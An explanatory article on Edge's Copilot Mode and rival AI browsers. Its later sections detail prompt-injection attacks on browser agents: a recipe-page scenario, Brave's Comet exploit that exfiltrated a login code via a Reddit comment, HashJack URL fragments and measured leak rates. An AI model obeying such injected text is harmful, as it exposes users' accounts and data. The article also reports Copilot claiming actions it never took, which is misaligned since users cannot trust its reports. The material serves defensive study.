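# Copilot Mode in Microsoft Edge: agentic browsing and the risk of prompt injection

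## What was Copilot Mode, and what could it do?

Copilot Mode was an optional setting in Microsoft Edge, the web browser that comes with Windows. Microsoft launched it on 28 July 2025 and retired it on 13 May 2026. With the setting on, Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, could read the pages a user had open and discuss them. From October 2025, it could also operate pages for a limited group of users in the United States, clicking buttons and filling in forms to complete a task. Most of these features are still available in Edge, but no longer under the Copilot Mode name.

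An AI browser is a web browser with a built-in AI assistant that can read the pages the user has open. Several companies released one in 2025. A browser agent is an AI system that clicks, types and navigates in a browser to complete a task for the user, which is called agentic browsing. Edge became both, but the difference matters for safety because an agent can send a bad email from the user's account, while an assistant that summarises a page badly only gives a bad answer. An agent also reads pages that strangers wrote, which exposes it to prompt injection, in which it obeys text on a page as if the user had typed it.

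### The launch in July 2025

Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot Mode in Edge* (2025) described the mode as an experiment, free "for a limited time" on Windows and Mac computers in every market where Copilot was available. Users had to switch it on and could switch it off in the settings.

The most visible change was the new tab page, which now held a single box for chat, search and web addresses. A more useful feature was multi-tab reasoning, which let Copilot answer a question from the contents of several open tabs at once. Someone with half a dozen holiday rentals open could ask which was closest to the beach and had a full kitchen. Copilot needed the user's permission to look at the tabs. It could also appear in a pane beside a web page to translate the text or convert the measurements in a recipe. Users could ask it aloud to find something on a page or to open a few tabs for comparing products.

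In July, Microsoft announced the voice feature under the heading "Actions", which then meant navigation. Copilot would open the product pages, but the user still had to order and pay. Confusingly, three months later the same word referred to something much more powerful.

Copilot could not yet run errands such as booking reservations. Microsoft described this ability as "coming soon" and said users would be able to give Copilot access to their browsing history and credentials for it. In Microsoft's example, Copilot would find a paddleboard rental near the office, check the weather, make the booking and suggest sunscreen. Journeys, a feature that sorts a person's browsing into topics and proposes what to do next, was also not yet available.

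### The release of October 2025

On 23 October, Microsoft released part of what it had promised. Its *Meet Copilot Mode in Edge* (2025) introduced Copilot Actions, the browser agent, as a free limited preview in the United States only. Users could tell Copilot in the chat box to unsubscribe them from shopping newsletters in their inbox or make a restaurant reservation. Voice worked for simple tasks such as opening a page and was due to support longer ones later.

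The same release let Copilot use browsing history to answer questions, such as one about a blue hoodie the user had seen the week before. The feature was off by default, and users could turn it on through a setting named Page Context.

Journeys also opened as a limited preview in the United States. It groups past browsing into topic cards on the new tab page, so a person can return to an abandoned project without having bookmarked anything. Windows Latest (2025), a news site that had tried the feature earlier that month, quoted Microsoft documentation saying that Journeys might start from the previous seven days of browsing activity, "excluding page content". Microsoft had deleted that documentation by the time the article appeared, so the seven-day figure is best read as the plan in early October. Windows Latest also found that Journeys did not accept work or school accounts.

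### How the agent carries out a task

Microsoft's help page *Browse with Copilot* gives the fullest public account of the agent, which was called Copilot Actions until May 2026. The October 2025 preview may have differed in details. The agent alternates between looking and acting, for example when it books a restaurant.

1. The user selects Browse with Copilot in the Copilot text box and types a request, such as "Book a table for two near the office on Friday at seven." Microsoft advises starting with a verb like "Open", "Find" or "Book", or with "On my current page…" if Copilot should use the page already in view.
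2. Copilot takes over the current tab or opens a new one in the same window. A cursor icon marks the tab so that the user can find it. Copilot takes a screenshot of the page, which is how it "sees" what is there.
3. It compares the picture with the request and chooses a next step. On a booking site that might be opening the calendar. The available moves are those of a person at a computer: selecting, scrolling, typing.
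4. Edge carries out the click or keystroke in the tab, where the user can watch and interrupt.
5. The page changes, so Copilot takes another screenshot and chooses again. If it has picked Thursday by mistake, the new picture shows Thursday, and it has a chance to notice.
6. Before it makes the reservation, Copilot asks for the user's attention. It does the same before buying something, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. If the form wants a card number, the user takes control of the tab and types it in.

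Copilot stops taking screenshots while the user has control and resumes only when the user restarts the task. It does not save what the user typed into the form, though Edge may.

Microsoft says that all actions, which include clicking, run locally in the browser. But the same help page mentions Copilot sending screenshots, so they evidently leave the tab to be interpreted, presumably on Microsoft's servers.

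The user in this example wrote one sentence. Nearly everything else the agent read while making the booking came from websites, and each screenshot added more.

Microsoft's own material is inconsistent about how much to trust the agent with. In October 2025, the company advertised it with an example in which it went through the user's inbox. But the help page lists email and banking among the "higher-risk" sites, where Copilot will ask the user to watch or take over. The page also advises against using the agent for financial activity, medical records or government identity numbers, describes the feature as experimental and recommends close monitoring. A user who follows that advice does less typing but has to concentrate almost as much.

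### What the agent can reach

Copilot works inside the user's own browser window, which gives it most of its abilities. It can access the tabs open in that window, so it can, for instance, summarise several and then act on the summary. It can also edit a document the user already has open, if the user explicitly asks.

Copilot can also use the browser's cookies, the small files that let a website recognise returning visitors and keep them signed in. Microsoft explains that if the user is signed in to a site that Copilot may visit, Copilot is signed in as well. Users can avoid this by deleting all cookies first or starting from a new browser profile, but they lose much of the convenience because Copilot can't then get at their orders or mail.

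Microsoft's help page says Copilot cannot access saved passwords, autofill data or the browser's wallet while it is browsing. That is narrower than the access to "credentials" Microsoft had talked of giving it in July 2025. The difference is smaller in practice, because cookies often keep a user signed in to an account without the password being entered again.

When Copilot only opens a site, the site keeps any camera, microphone and location permissions the user granted it earlier. Once Copilot begins to click, search or scroll there, Edge temporarily suspends those permissions.

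Copilot saves its screenshots with the conversation so that the user can review what it did. Microsoft keeps them for up to 30 days, or until the user deletes the conversation if that comes sooner, and says it never uses them for training. The history also holds the user's prompts, Copilot's replies and a record of its work. For the newsletter errand, pictures of the inbox and anything else on the screen would stay in the history for up to a month unless the user cleared them.

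### The edition for work

Microsoft announced a version of Copilot Mode for companies on 18 November 2025 at Ignite, its yearly conference for business customers. Microsoft's *Edge for Business presents* (2025) described this version as built on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the paid assistant that can draw on an organisation's files, mail and calendars. Its browser agent was called Agent Mode and worked only on sites the employer had approved.

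In this edition, Copilot could reason across up to 30 open tabs, whether web pages, internal sites, PDFs or Microsoft files. It could also find pages from the last three months of browsing history when an employee described them in ordinary words, summarise YouTube videos, and prepare a Daily Briefing of meetings and tasks. On the day of the announcement, though, customers could switch on only the new tab page. Microsoft had everything else in private preview and planned a public preview for February 2026.

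By September 2026, Microsoft's British product page, *Edge for Business*, listed video summaries and answers across 30 tabs as available, but still listed Daily Briefing and the history search as "coming soon".

Microsoft did not release the agent until 20 May 2026, and then only as a limited preview that administrators had to ask to join, according to its *New in Edge for Business* (2026). Users needed a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, and organisations in the European Economic Area could not take part. Microsoft's policy documentation says the agent needs Edge version 148 or later on Windows or Mac, does not run on phones, and starts only when a user explicitly calls it up. Employees do this from a menu in the side pane. According to Microsoft's *Configure browsing with Copilot*, the agent hands control back to the employee to sign in and to take the final step of saving or submitting a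 form.

### The retirement of Copilot Mode

Microsoft ended Copilot Mode for consumers a week before that preview opened. Microsoft's *New updates to Edge across desktop and mobile* (2026) gave simplicity as the reason, since the features were now built into Edge and no longer needed a separate mode. Copilot still needed users' permission to read their tabs or history. People who had used Copilot Mode kept early access to new features through a programme named Copilot in Edge Preview. At work, separate controls for each feature replaced the mode's single switch.

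The features fared differently.

| Feature | 28 July 2025 | 23 October 2025 | From 13 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box for chat, search and addresses | Working | Working | Ordinary Edge, desktop and mobile |
| Multi-tab reasoning | Working | Working | Ordinary Edge, desktop and mobile |
| Voice | Navigation | Simple tasks | Ordinary Edge, desktop and mobile |
| Answers from browsing history | Promised | Working, if the user opts in | Ordinary Edge, if the user opts in |
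| Journeys | Promised | Limited preview, US | Free on desktop in seven English-language markets; on mobile, US only |
| Multi-step tasks | Promised | Copilot Actions: free limited preview, US | Browse with Copilot: Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers, US, desktop |

Journeys ended up free, although Windows Latest had thought in October 2025 that it might cost $20. The agent was free at first but later required Microsoft 365 Premium, a paid subscription for individuals. Microsoft mentioned this change only in a footnote, where it also renamed Copilot Actions. As a result, fewer people can use the agent than any other part of Copilot Mode, and it raises the hardest safety questions.

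### After Ignite 2026

During 2026, Microsoft shifted its workplace focus to another product, Copilot Cowork. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) describes it as a platform that "plans and finishes multistep work" and runs on models from several developers, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Cowork writes documents, builds slide decks and sends email, and it can use a browser when a task requires one. Microsoft says nearly 80% of the Fortune 500 use Cowork, but that figure doesn't show how many let it browse.

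Cowork became generally available to Microsoft 365 Copilot customers on 16 June 2026, as Thurrott's *Microsoft’s Copilot Cowork Goes Out of Preview* (2026) reported. At that point, only members of Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, could let Cowork use Edge.

*Copilot Cowork browser use* (Nopanen, 2026), a blogger's account of a trial in August, shows how Cowork differed from Browse with Copilot. Cowork worked in a hidden Edge tab with the user's existing sign-ins, and the user followed along through chat messages and a side panel instead of watching the cursor move. The user's browser session had to stay active, which ruled out scheduled overnight jobs. Nopanen had Cowork build a custom assistant from a written specification in Agent Builder, one of Microsoft's own web tools. It succeeded on some attempts but not all, and once it failed to find the right data source. These were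 a few runs by one enthusiast on a preview, enough to show that Cowork could do the task but was not yet dependable.

Microsoft's documentation states that the session, cookies and credentials stay in the local copy of Edge and do not go to Cowork's servers. The feature is off until an administrator enables it, and Microsoft charges for browser tasks based on usage.

Microsoft brought the two strands together at Ignite in November 2026. The Chinese technology news outlet 快科技, in *微软Edge浏览器彻底变身！微软把AI深度融入* (2026), reported that employees can now give Cowork a task from the Edge side pane and have it work across several pages. It said the feature is generally available to organisations that hold Microsoft 365 Copilot licences and pay by usage. A Skills Recorder was due in preview before the end of the year, to turn a procedure someone has performed once in the browser into a skill Cowork can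 repeat. Another preview lets companies run agents from Microsoft or other suppliers in a separate, managed browser window. The report is second-hand, but it fits Microsoft's product page *The enterprise browser for secure AI at work*, which now puts Cowork first and lists tools for seeing and governing browser agents under "What's Next".

Less has changed for personal users. Browse with Copilot is available to Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers in the United States, and Microsoft says more markets will follow but has not given a date. Cowork for personal accounts has been in preview since at least August 2026, according to Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* (2026). 快科技 noted that Microsoft had not said whether or when the Edge features announced at Ignite would reach the consumer browser.

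## How did it compare with the other AI browsers of 2025?

Copilot Mode came out in July 2025, after two rivals had appeared earlier that month, and three more followed by the end of October. At launch it could do less on its own than most of them, though it was free.

### The order of the launches

Agents that operate websites came before this group of browsers. OpenAI's Operator dates from January 2025, according to a timeline on the website No Hacks.

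Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, released the Comet browser on 9 July. Its assistant could send an email or buy a product as well as answer questions about a page, according to Engadget's *Perplexity's Comet AI browser is available now for $200 per month*. At first, the browser was available only to some people from a waitlist and subscribers to Max, Perplexity's top plan, which cost $200 per month. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI startups believe Google’s Chrome is vulnerable to a new wave of intelligent browsers*, described Comet as leading a push by startups into one of Google's biggest businesses.

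OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, a mode of the ChatGPT chatbot, not a browser. It works on a virtual computer that OpenAI provides. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), Pro subscribers could send it 400 messages a month and other paying users 40. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a catalogue on MIT's website, lists monthly prices of $20 for Plus and $200 for Pro.

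Microsoft launched Copilot Mode next, on 28 July. On 26 August, Anthropic began a trial of Claude for Chrome, an extension for Google's browser that could click buttons and fill in forms. Anthropic limited the trial to 1,000 subscribers because it still had security weaknesses to fix, according to its *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. These subscribers were on the Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025). By 16 September, Anthropic had let in 10,000 subscribers.

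Google moved more slowly. *Go behind the browser with Chrome's new AI features* (Torres, 2025) announced Gemini in Chrome on 18 September for desktop users in the United States with their language set to English. Gemini could explain a page, compare several tabs and schedule meetings through Google Calendar. Torres, who runs the Chrome product, said it would book haircuts and order groceries on web pages "in the coming months".

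On 21 October, OpenAI released its own browser for Mac, ChatGPT Atlas (*Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025). The browser was free, but only paying customers got the agent. Copilot Actions arrived two days later.

| Product | New browser or addition? | Whose browser did the agent use? | Could it act on pages at launch? | Who could use it at launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, 9 July | New browser | The user's | Yes | Max subscribers, $200 a month, and some waitlist users |
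| ChatGPT agent, 17 July | Mode of a chatbot | A remote one | Yes | ChatGPT Plus, Pro and Team subscribers |
| Copilot Mode, 28 July | Addition to Edge | The user's | Only to open pages; whole tasks from 23 October | Free; whole tasks in a limited US preview |
| Claude for Chrome, 26 August | Extension for Chrome | The user's | Yes | 1,000 Max subscribers, $100 or $200 a month |
| Gemini in Chrome, 18 September | Addition to Chrome | No browser agent yet | No, apart from links to Google's own apps | US desktop users in English |
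| ChatGPT Atlas, 21 October | New browser | The user's | Yes | Browser free on Mac; agent for Plus, Pro and Business |

### Remote and local agents

The third column of the table matters most for both usefulness and risk. A remote agent works in a browser on one of the AI company's machines, while a local agent works in the browser on the user's computer, though its AI model normally runs on the company's servers.

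Suppose someone asks an agent for their usual weekly groceries. When a remote browser first opens the shop's website, it has no cookies from earlier visits, so the shop shows the sign-in page. The user has to take over the remote browser and type the password, which OpenAI says it does not collect or store, before the agent can look up past orders. A local browser probably already has the shop's cookie, so the account opens signed in and the agent can start filling the basket. Windows Latest, which saw Microsoft's agent in testing in early October 2025, described it as browsing "as you", though the user still had to step in if a site required a password or a security code.

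A local agent also looks more like its user to the website. According to the AI Agent Index's entry *Comet*, requests from that browser appear to come from the user's home internet address, and sites have no documented way to tell the agent from the user. A shop that blocks automated visitors from data centres would presumably let the agent through.

The drawback is that a misled local agent can try to use any account signed in on that browser. A remote agent can reach only the accounts the user has signed in to on the remote machine, plus any connected services, such as Gmail. When OpenAI launched Atlas, it warned that hidden instructions on a page could lead the agent to steal data from signed-in sites. It offered a logged-out mode as one protection, but using that mode removes most of the reason for having a local agent.

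The gap narrows with use because cookies stay on the remote machine after a task. Someone who signs in to a new site every week gradually builds up much the same exposure, at least until they press the button that clears everything. Because the remote machine is separate, OpenAI can let ChatGPT agent run code and download files there, which would be dangerous on the user's own computer. In Atlas, OpenAI barred the agent from doing either, and from opening other apps, presumably because the files and apps there belong to the user.

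Microsoft tried both designs and, confusingly, gave them the same name. Before it put an agent in Edge, it offered one through Copilot Labs, its site for experiments. Microsoft's *Copilot Actions* described an agent that opened its own copy of Edge on a virtual machine and could not reach passwords saved on the user's computer. Copilot Pro subscribers in the United States could start it from any modern desktop browser and have it book a table through OpenTable or a room through Booking.com. The agent Microsoft put in Edge in October did similar errands in the user's own browser, with the user's cookies.

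OpenAI made the same move when it went from ChatGPT agent to Atlas, and advertised the result as faster and better at using what the user was already browsing. Both companies evidently thought the convenience was worth the greater exposure.

### Was Edge early?

On launch day, SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft turns Edge into an AI agent with new Copilot Mode* (2025) said that Edge offered agentic AI within a desktop browser, which ChatGPT still did not. The article was right that ChatGPT agent worked on a virtual computer and could not see what the user had open. But calling Edge an agent in July overstated what it could do. Edge could open a few product pages when asked aloud, while ChatGPT agent could also buy something. Comet, which had been out for 19 days, could make purchases too, and it worked in the user's own browser.

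Edge caught up with Comet on this point on 23 October, 15 weeks after Comet's release.

One report from the time, by Notebookcheck, suggests a more capable product, with an "Action mode" in which Copilot operated websites inside a virtualised browser while the user watched. This closely matches the agent in Copilot Labs, so it was probably the same thing. If so, Microsoft had a working agent in July 2025, but it was for paying subscribers and ran in a remote browser rather than the customer's own Edge.

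Edge has a better claim to have been early when compared with Chrome. Edge users could ask questions across their tabs about seven weeks before Google announced the same ability. They also got an agent first, though only in a limited preview. Chrome's agent, auto browse, followed in January 2026, according to No Hacks.

### What Microsoft gained by using Edge

Microsoft revamped Edge, while Perplexity and OpenAI built separate AI browsers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Microsoft boss says its new AI-infused web browsing experience is like…*, described this choice as a bet that a personal assistant would help Microsoft compete with Chrome and the newcomers.

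Copilot Mode's main advantage was reach, because Edge comes with Windows. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Browser Wars Are Back With AI Agents* called this distribution that rivals cannot match. To try Atlas, people had to download it and import their bookmarks, passwords and history, while Edge users only had to change a setting. Their browser already had the open tabs and signed-in accounts that make a local agent useful. The same article argued that company IT departments were more willing to tolerate AI in Edge, which already had security controls, than a standalone AI product.

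Chrome dominates the browser market even though every new Windows computer comes with Edge. Chrome users have their open tabs and sign-ins in Chrome, where Google can offer them an assistant as easily as Microsoft can in Edge. Preinstalling Edge therefore gave Microsoft a much smaller advantage over Google than over Perplexity and OpenAI.

Learning a different browser is not hard. Edge, Comet and Atlas all use Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and Consumer Reports' *Should You Use an AI Browser Like ChatGPT Atlas?* found them familiar in everyday use. Its reviewer still thought the AI features were not compelling enough to make most people switch. That helps the company whose browser people already use, which for most is Google.

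Edge also drew less notice from researchers as an agent than the new browsers did. The AI Agent Index (2025) covers 30 agents. Its five browser agents include Comet, Atlas and Opera Neon, but its only Microsoft entry is Copilot Agents, a business product. The selection reflects what researchers chose to study and is weak evidence of how many people used Edge's agent.

### How well did the agent work?

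Consumer Reports gave the same three tasks to Atlas, Comet and Edge soon after Atlas came out. The reviewer, Nicholas De Leon, used Edge as his main desktop browser, so unfamiliarity with it is unlikely to explain Edge's results.

| Task | Atlas | Comet | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a Mexican restaurant in Tucson | About 90 seconds | Nearly 3 minutes, after first searching in the Caribbean | Got stuck for over 2 minutes and failed; second try worked in over 2 minutes |
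| Compare two laptops in a table | 2 minutes 5 seconds, accurate | About 2 minutes without the makers' pages; second try about 90 seconds, still unsure of its data | 6.5 minutes, after a vague first answer |
| Summarise the last five emails | About 2.5 minutes, accurate | About 40 seconds, accurate | About 1 minute, accurate |

Edge did best on the email task, which only required reading. De Leon had already signed in to Gmail in another tab, and Copilot asked for one-time permission to look at it, which he considered a reasonable balance between ability and control. He was less happy when it stopped during the laptop task to ask whether it could visit Samsung's website. Such interruptions took up some of the task's 6.5 minutes, and although he understood the caution, he thought they defeated the purpose of handing over the task.

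None of the three browsers saved much time. De Leon found it just as easy to book the table himself in OpenTable's phone app, and the comparison in Edge took longer than doing it by hand.

*Microsoft Edge's new Copilot Mode turns on more AI features*, a hands-on article from the October release, describes a more worrying problem: Copilot sometimes misreported what it had done. It did unsubscribe the reporter from a mailing list, one of Microsoft's examples. But it also reported deleting an email that was still there and sending one it had not sent. When asked for a table at the Hard Rock Cafe in New York on 26 November, it chose 26 October and told the reporter it had selected the November date.

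A slow agent wastes a few minutes, but if an agent reports success when it has failed, the user may not find out until the reply never comes or the restaurant has no booking. Anyone who followed this task just from the chat would have thought it had gone well, because the mistake was visible only in the calendar on the restaurant's page.

The two reporters were testing preview software and tried most tasks only once or twice, so the exact times could easily differ on another day. The trials do show that the agent could finish simple errands and that its reports on them were unreliable. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East wrote that updates through October improved Copilot Actions after early reliability problems, but gave no figures. Consumer Reports' failed restaurant booking came after Atlas's launch on 21 October, so problems evidently remained.

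The companies' own numbers are not enough to compare the browsers. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent scored 68.9% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, but Microsoft's launch posts of July and October included no success rate for Edge.

### The products in late 2026

Perplexity made Comet free to everyone on 2 October 2025, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, though the AI Agent Index lists Comet's agent as part of the $20 Pro plan. Microsoft, by contrast, began charging for Edge's agent, which had been free, and still limits it to the United States.

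Reading across tabs has become a common browser feature. Google Chrome has had both an assistant and an agent since January 2026, which ended Edge's lead over its largest competitor.

OpenAI has moved away from the products it launched in 2025. It has marked its announcement of ChatGPT agent as outdated and points readers to newer tools. According to the technology research site AIMultiple, OpenAI said in March 2026 that it would merge Atlas with ChatGPT and Codex, its programming agent, into a single desktop app. The plan left unclear when or whether Windows users would get Atlas as a separate browser.

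## How can a web page misdirect a browser agent, and what have tests shown?

A web page can misdirect a browser agent through prompt injection if the agent mistakes text on the page for the user's instructions. The attack is called indirect when the instructions are in a page, web address or document that the AI system reads. The attacker does not need access to the user's computer or ownership of the website, since a comment under an article can be enough.

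Researchers have made this attack work many times against Comet and Atlas, but there is less evidence on Edge. Two published tests included Copilot in Edge, but they examined what it told the user, not what it clicked. There appears to be no published test of prompt injection against Copilot Actions or Browse with Copilot.

### Why a model confuses page text with instructions

An ordinary program keeps its instructions separate from the data it processes. If a word processor opens a letter containing the sentence "delete this file", it displays the sentence without deleting the file.

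A language model has no such separation. Before each step, the software around it combines the developer's rules, the user's request and whatever the agent has read so far into one long input, and the model predicts what should come next. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weakness to this mixing, because the software has no reliable way to preserve the boundary between instructions and data. Developers can label page text as untrusted and train the model to respect the label, but the label is only more input, and unfamiliar wording can defeat the training. Screenshots don't solve the problem, because the model also reads the words in the image.

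The agent can't ignore every instruction on a page, because it has to follow many of them to complete a task, such as "choose a date" or "enter your postcode". Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *BrowseSafe++* that button labels, menus and help text are all legitimate instructions. The agent must judge which ones serve the user's purpose, and an attacker can write text that seems to serve it.

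Some models recognise an injection and follow it anyway. Chen and colleagues had 15 models both check pages for injections and carry out tasks on them, and some obeyed text they had flagged. Khodayari and colleagues saw the same thing in six of 5,200 runs, for example when a model followed an instruction on the page to switch to German.

### Microsoft's recipe example

Microsoft illustrates the danger with a user who asks Copilot to order the ingredients from a recipe page. Hidden text on the page directs Copilot to visit another site and collect sensitive information instead. Microsoft leaves out the steps in between, which would probably go like this:

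1. The user opens the recipe and asks Copilot to order what it calls for. This is the only instruction the user gives.
2. Copilot reads the page to find the ingredients. Near the flour and eggs is a passage that its author has concealed from human readers.
3. The request, the ingredients and the concealed passage are now all part of the model's input. If the passage poses as a stage of the ordering process, opening another site may look like a sensible next step.
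4. Copilot opens that site. If the user is already signed in there, Copilot sees the account, perhaps with a home address and past orders.
5. Those details are now in Copilot's record of the task. To get them to the attacker, Copilot still has to put them somewhere the attacker can look, such as a form or a public comment.

Microsoft's example stops at the fourth step. Edge may also interrupt the sequence, for instance by prompting the user to approve a site that seems unrelated to the task.

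Microsoft doesn't explain how Copilot would notice text that a person can't see. Its help page describes an agent that works from screenshots, where white text on a white background is also invisible. Copilot may also receive the page's underlying text, or Microsoft may have had tiny or faint print in mind. How Copilot reads the page matters because converting a page from one form to another can remove an injection, as Chen and colleagues note. But an attacker could also write instructions in plain sight, since a user who has delegated the shopping to Copilot is unlikely to read every comment under the recipe.

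Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025), published the day Copilot Actions came out, called prompt injection "not a theoretical concern". It said that researchers, including Microsoft's security teams, had already published attacks that took control of early browser agents.

### How an agent gets around the same-origin policy

A script is a small program that runs as part of a web page. The browser's same-origin policy stops a script on one site from reading another site's data. Without it, a script on a recipe page could read the webmail open in the next tab.

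*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an origin by three parts of a web address: the scheme (http or https), the host name and the port number, which the browser usually fills in. When a script requests data, the browser compares the origin of the script's page with the origin of the data and refuses the request unless all three parts match.

People often carry data across this boundary. A traveller might copy a booking reference from an email into an airline's form, and the policy allows it because the traveller chose to do so. A browser agent can do the same by reading the email, keeping the reference in its record of the task and typing it into the form. The browser doesn't block this because no script has requested another site's data. But the agent may be following an instruction written on the form. Wang and colleagues compare such text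 to a script that runs in the agent instead of the browser.

Multi-tab reasoning also puts text from different sites into the same input. If Copilot reads a bank page and a recipe to answer one question, that input contains both the account balance and the recipe's text, which a stranger wrote. An agent that can type into websites has many more ways to pass the balance on than an assistant that can only reply in a chat pane.

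Brave, which makes a rival browser, demonstrated a complete theft of this kind in Comet. In *Agentic Browser Security*, published by Brave on 20 August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib described hiding instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. When the user clicked Comet's button to summarise the page, Comet looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted both the address and the code as a reply on Reddit, all without further action from the user. Anyone who saw the reply could have taken over the Perplexity account.

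According to Chaikin and Sahib, Comet gave its model part of the page without distinguishing it from the user's request. They reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity acknowledged it and applied an incomplete fix two days later. A test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was gone, but after publication Brave found that Perplexity still hadn't fully fixed it. Brave was building its own browser agent and had a commercial reason to publicise a competitor's flaw, but Perplexity's acknowledgement makes the finding hard to dismiss. In a later note, *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Sahib says that Brave's subsequent disclosures proved Comet was not an isolated case.

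### The tests that included Edge

*HashJack* (Simonovich, 2025) describes a way to hide instructions in a web address, after the "#" sign. This part, called the fragment, usually tells the browser which part of a page to show. The page is genuine, and the site's owner sees nothing unusual because the browser doesn't send the fragment to the website. But some AI browsers passed the full address to their assistants. The attack worked when a user opened a doctored link and then asked the assistant a question.

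Simonovich tried six scenarios in Edge, Comet and Gemini in Chrome. Five worked at least partly in Edge, where Copilot displayed false market news, an altered drug dose, fraudulent support contacts, unsafe technical instructions and a link to a fake login page. Edge showed a confirmation dialog before opening a link the user clicked. This can help the user avoid the fake login page, but it doesn't protect against false information that Copilot displays, such as the altered dose.

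The sixth scenario tried to send the user's bank details to the attacker in the background. It succeeded in Comet, but Copilot in Edge sent no data out automatically, partly because it could not yet carry out tasks on web pages when Simonovich tested it. He reported the problem to Microsoft on 20 August 2025, two months before Copilot Actions, and the later agent might have behaved differently.

Microsoft confirmed the issue on 12 September and reported a fix on 27 October, four days after the Copilot Actions preview opened. The company told Simonovich's employer, Cato Networks, that it had fully resolved the issue and had looked for variants. Simonovich does not describe retesting Edge. Perplexity applied its final fix on 18 November, while Google classed the behaviour as intended and had not changed it by publication. The same prompts failed in Atlas and Claude for Chrome.

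Cato sells security products, and the article recommends several of them as protection. The article also doesn't state how many times Simonovich tried each attack, so it shows that HashJack could work in Edge but not how often it does.

A November 2026 test does give rates. Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Servitude*, put fake customer reviews on a page they controlled and asked four browser agents to recommend a business. One version of the reviews contained instructions to the AI. The other gave none, but falsely warned of safety hazards at competing businesses and praised the attacker's listing. The researchers ran each version 20 times per agent.

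| Agent | Chose the attacker's listing after fake safety warnings | Chose it after injected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Edge with Copilot | 100% | 20% |
| Brave's assistant | 100% | 100% |
| Comet | 60% | 0% |
| OpenAI's Codex browser | 20% | 0% |

The fake warnings aren't prompt injection in the strict sense, because the agent reasons from false information instead of following an injected instruction. Their success seems to depend on the threat of harm. In separate trials on language models, Zendel and colleagues found that fake hazards succeeded in 60.4% of queries, but fake accusations of unethical conduct succeeded in only 8.2%. Telling the models to look for independent support before rejecting a business on safety grounds cut the attack's success rate from 68.4% to 3.6%, against attackers who had not adapted to the new rule.

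Edge's 20% rate comes from four of 20 trials on a single page, so the true rate could be much lower or higher. The result suggests that Copilot still sometimes followed instructions written by strangers a year after Microsoft fixed HashJack. But the researchers asked only for a recommendation, and Copilot did not book or buy anything.

### How often Comet and Atlas carried data across

Wang and colleagues measured the cross-site problem directly in June 2026. They built imitations of ten kinds of pages that hold private information, including banking, email and pharmacy accounts, and paired each with five kinds of pages where an agent might write something, for 50 pairings in total. In each run, the user had the agent do an ordinary task on the private page and then another on the second page, such as replying to a comment. The second page contained an injected request for the private data.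 The researchers counted a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted.

The researchers had to operate Comet and Atlas by hand, so they ran each pairing three times, or 150 runs per browser and model. The table gives the number of violations in the 30 runs for each kind of second page.

| Where the agent wrote | Atlas with GPT-5.5 | Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Comet with Gemini 3.1 Pro |
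|---|---|---|---|
| Google Forms | 29 | 28 | 30 |
| Reddit | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| X | 19 | 17 | 11 |
| Discord | 19 | 14 | 16 |
| GitHub | 12 | 15 | 23 |
| **Total, of 150** | **99** | **92** | **100** |

Atlas leaked the personal data in 66% of runs, and Comet leaked it in 61% to 67% across three models, including GPT-5.4. Leaks were most common on Google Forms in every configuration, probably because typing personal details into a form looks normal. An attacker can also write a whole form, but can write only a post or comment on a site such as Reddit.

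Every run included an attack, so these rates don't measure how likely a user is to lose data on an ordinary day. However, Wang and colleagues used only handwritten attacks on Comet and Atlas. They also tested three open-source agents with software that rewrote the injected text after each failure, which raised the violation rate from 42% to 84% in one pairing.

Data can also leak from one site to another without an attacker. The researchers asked BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, to summarise a page and put the summary in a text box on that page. The page contained an embedded page from another site, and in every run BrowserOS copied private data from the embedded page into the text box.

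The tests did not include Edge. Edge's agent also reads signed-in pages and types into others, which makes the leak possible, but Edge's own checks might have stopped some of these attacks.

Wang and colleagues built a remedy for BrowserOS, SOPGuard, which applies the same-origin idea to the agent. Whenever the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the content with its origin. Anything the agent derives from that content, such as a summary or an average, inherits the label. Before the agent types anything into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with that page's origin. If any label differs, it pauses and prompts the user to approve or deny the transfer. The traveller's booking reference would also trigger this prompt, and the traveller would approve the transfer.

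SOPGuard reduced violations in the main tests to zero. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, or less than five seconds on average, and the agent completed about as many of them as before. The developer also pays for extra use of the AI model, because the model has to work out which sources each new piece of text came from. An attacker can try to mislead the model about those sources. Software that rewrote its attacks to do this succeeded slightly more often than before, but needed many more attempts. The result also depends on users reading the warnings, since a transfer that the user approves doesn't count as a violation.

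### Injections on real websites

Attackers' prompt injections on the open web have so far been much cruder than the ones researchers write. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for known injection phrases and checked the matches, partly by hand. They added results from two search services for internet-connected servers and confirmed a total of 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About eight in every million pages in the crawl contained one.

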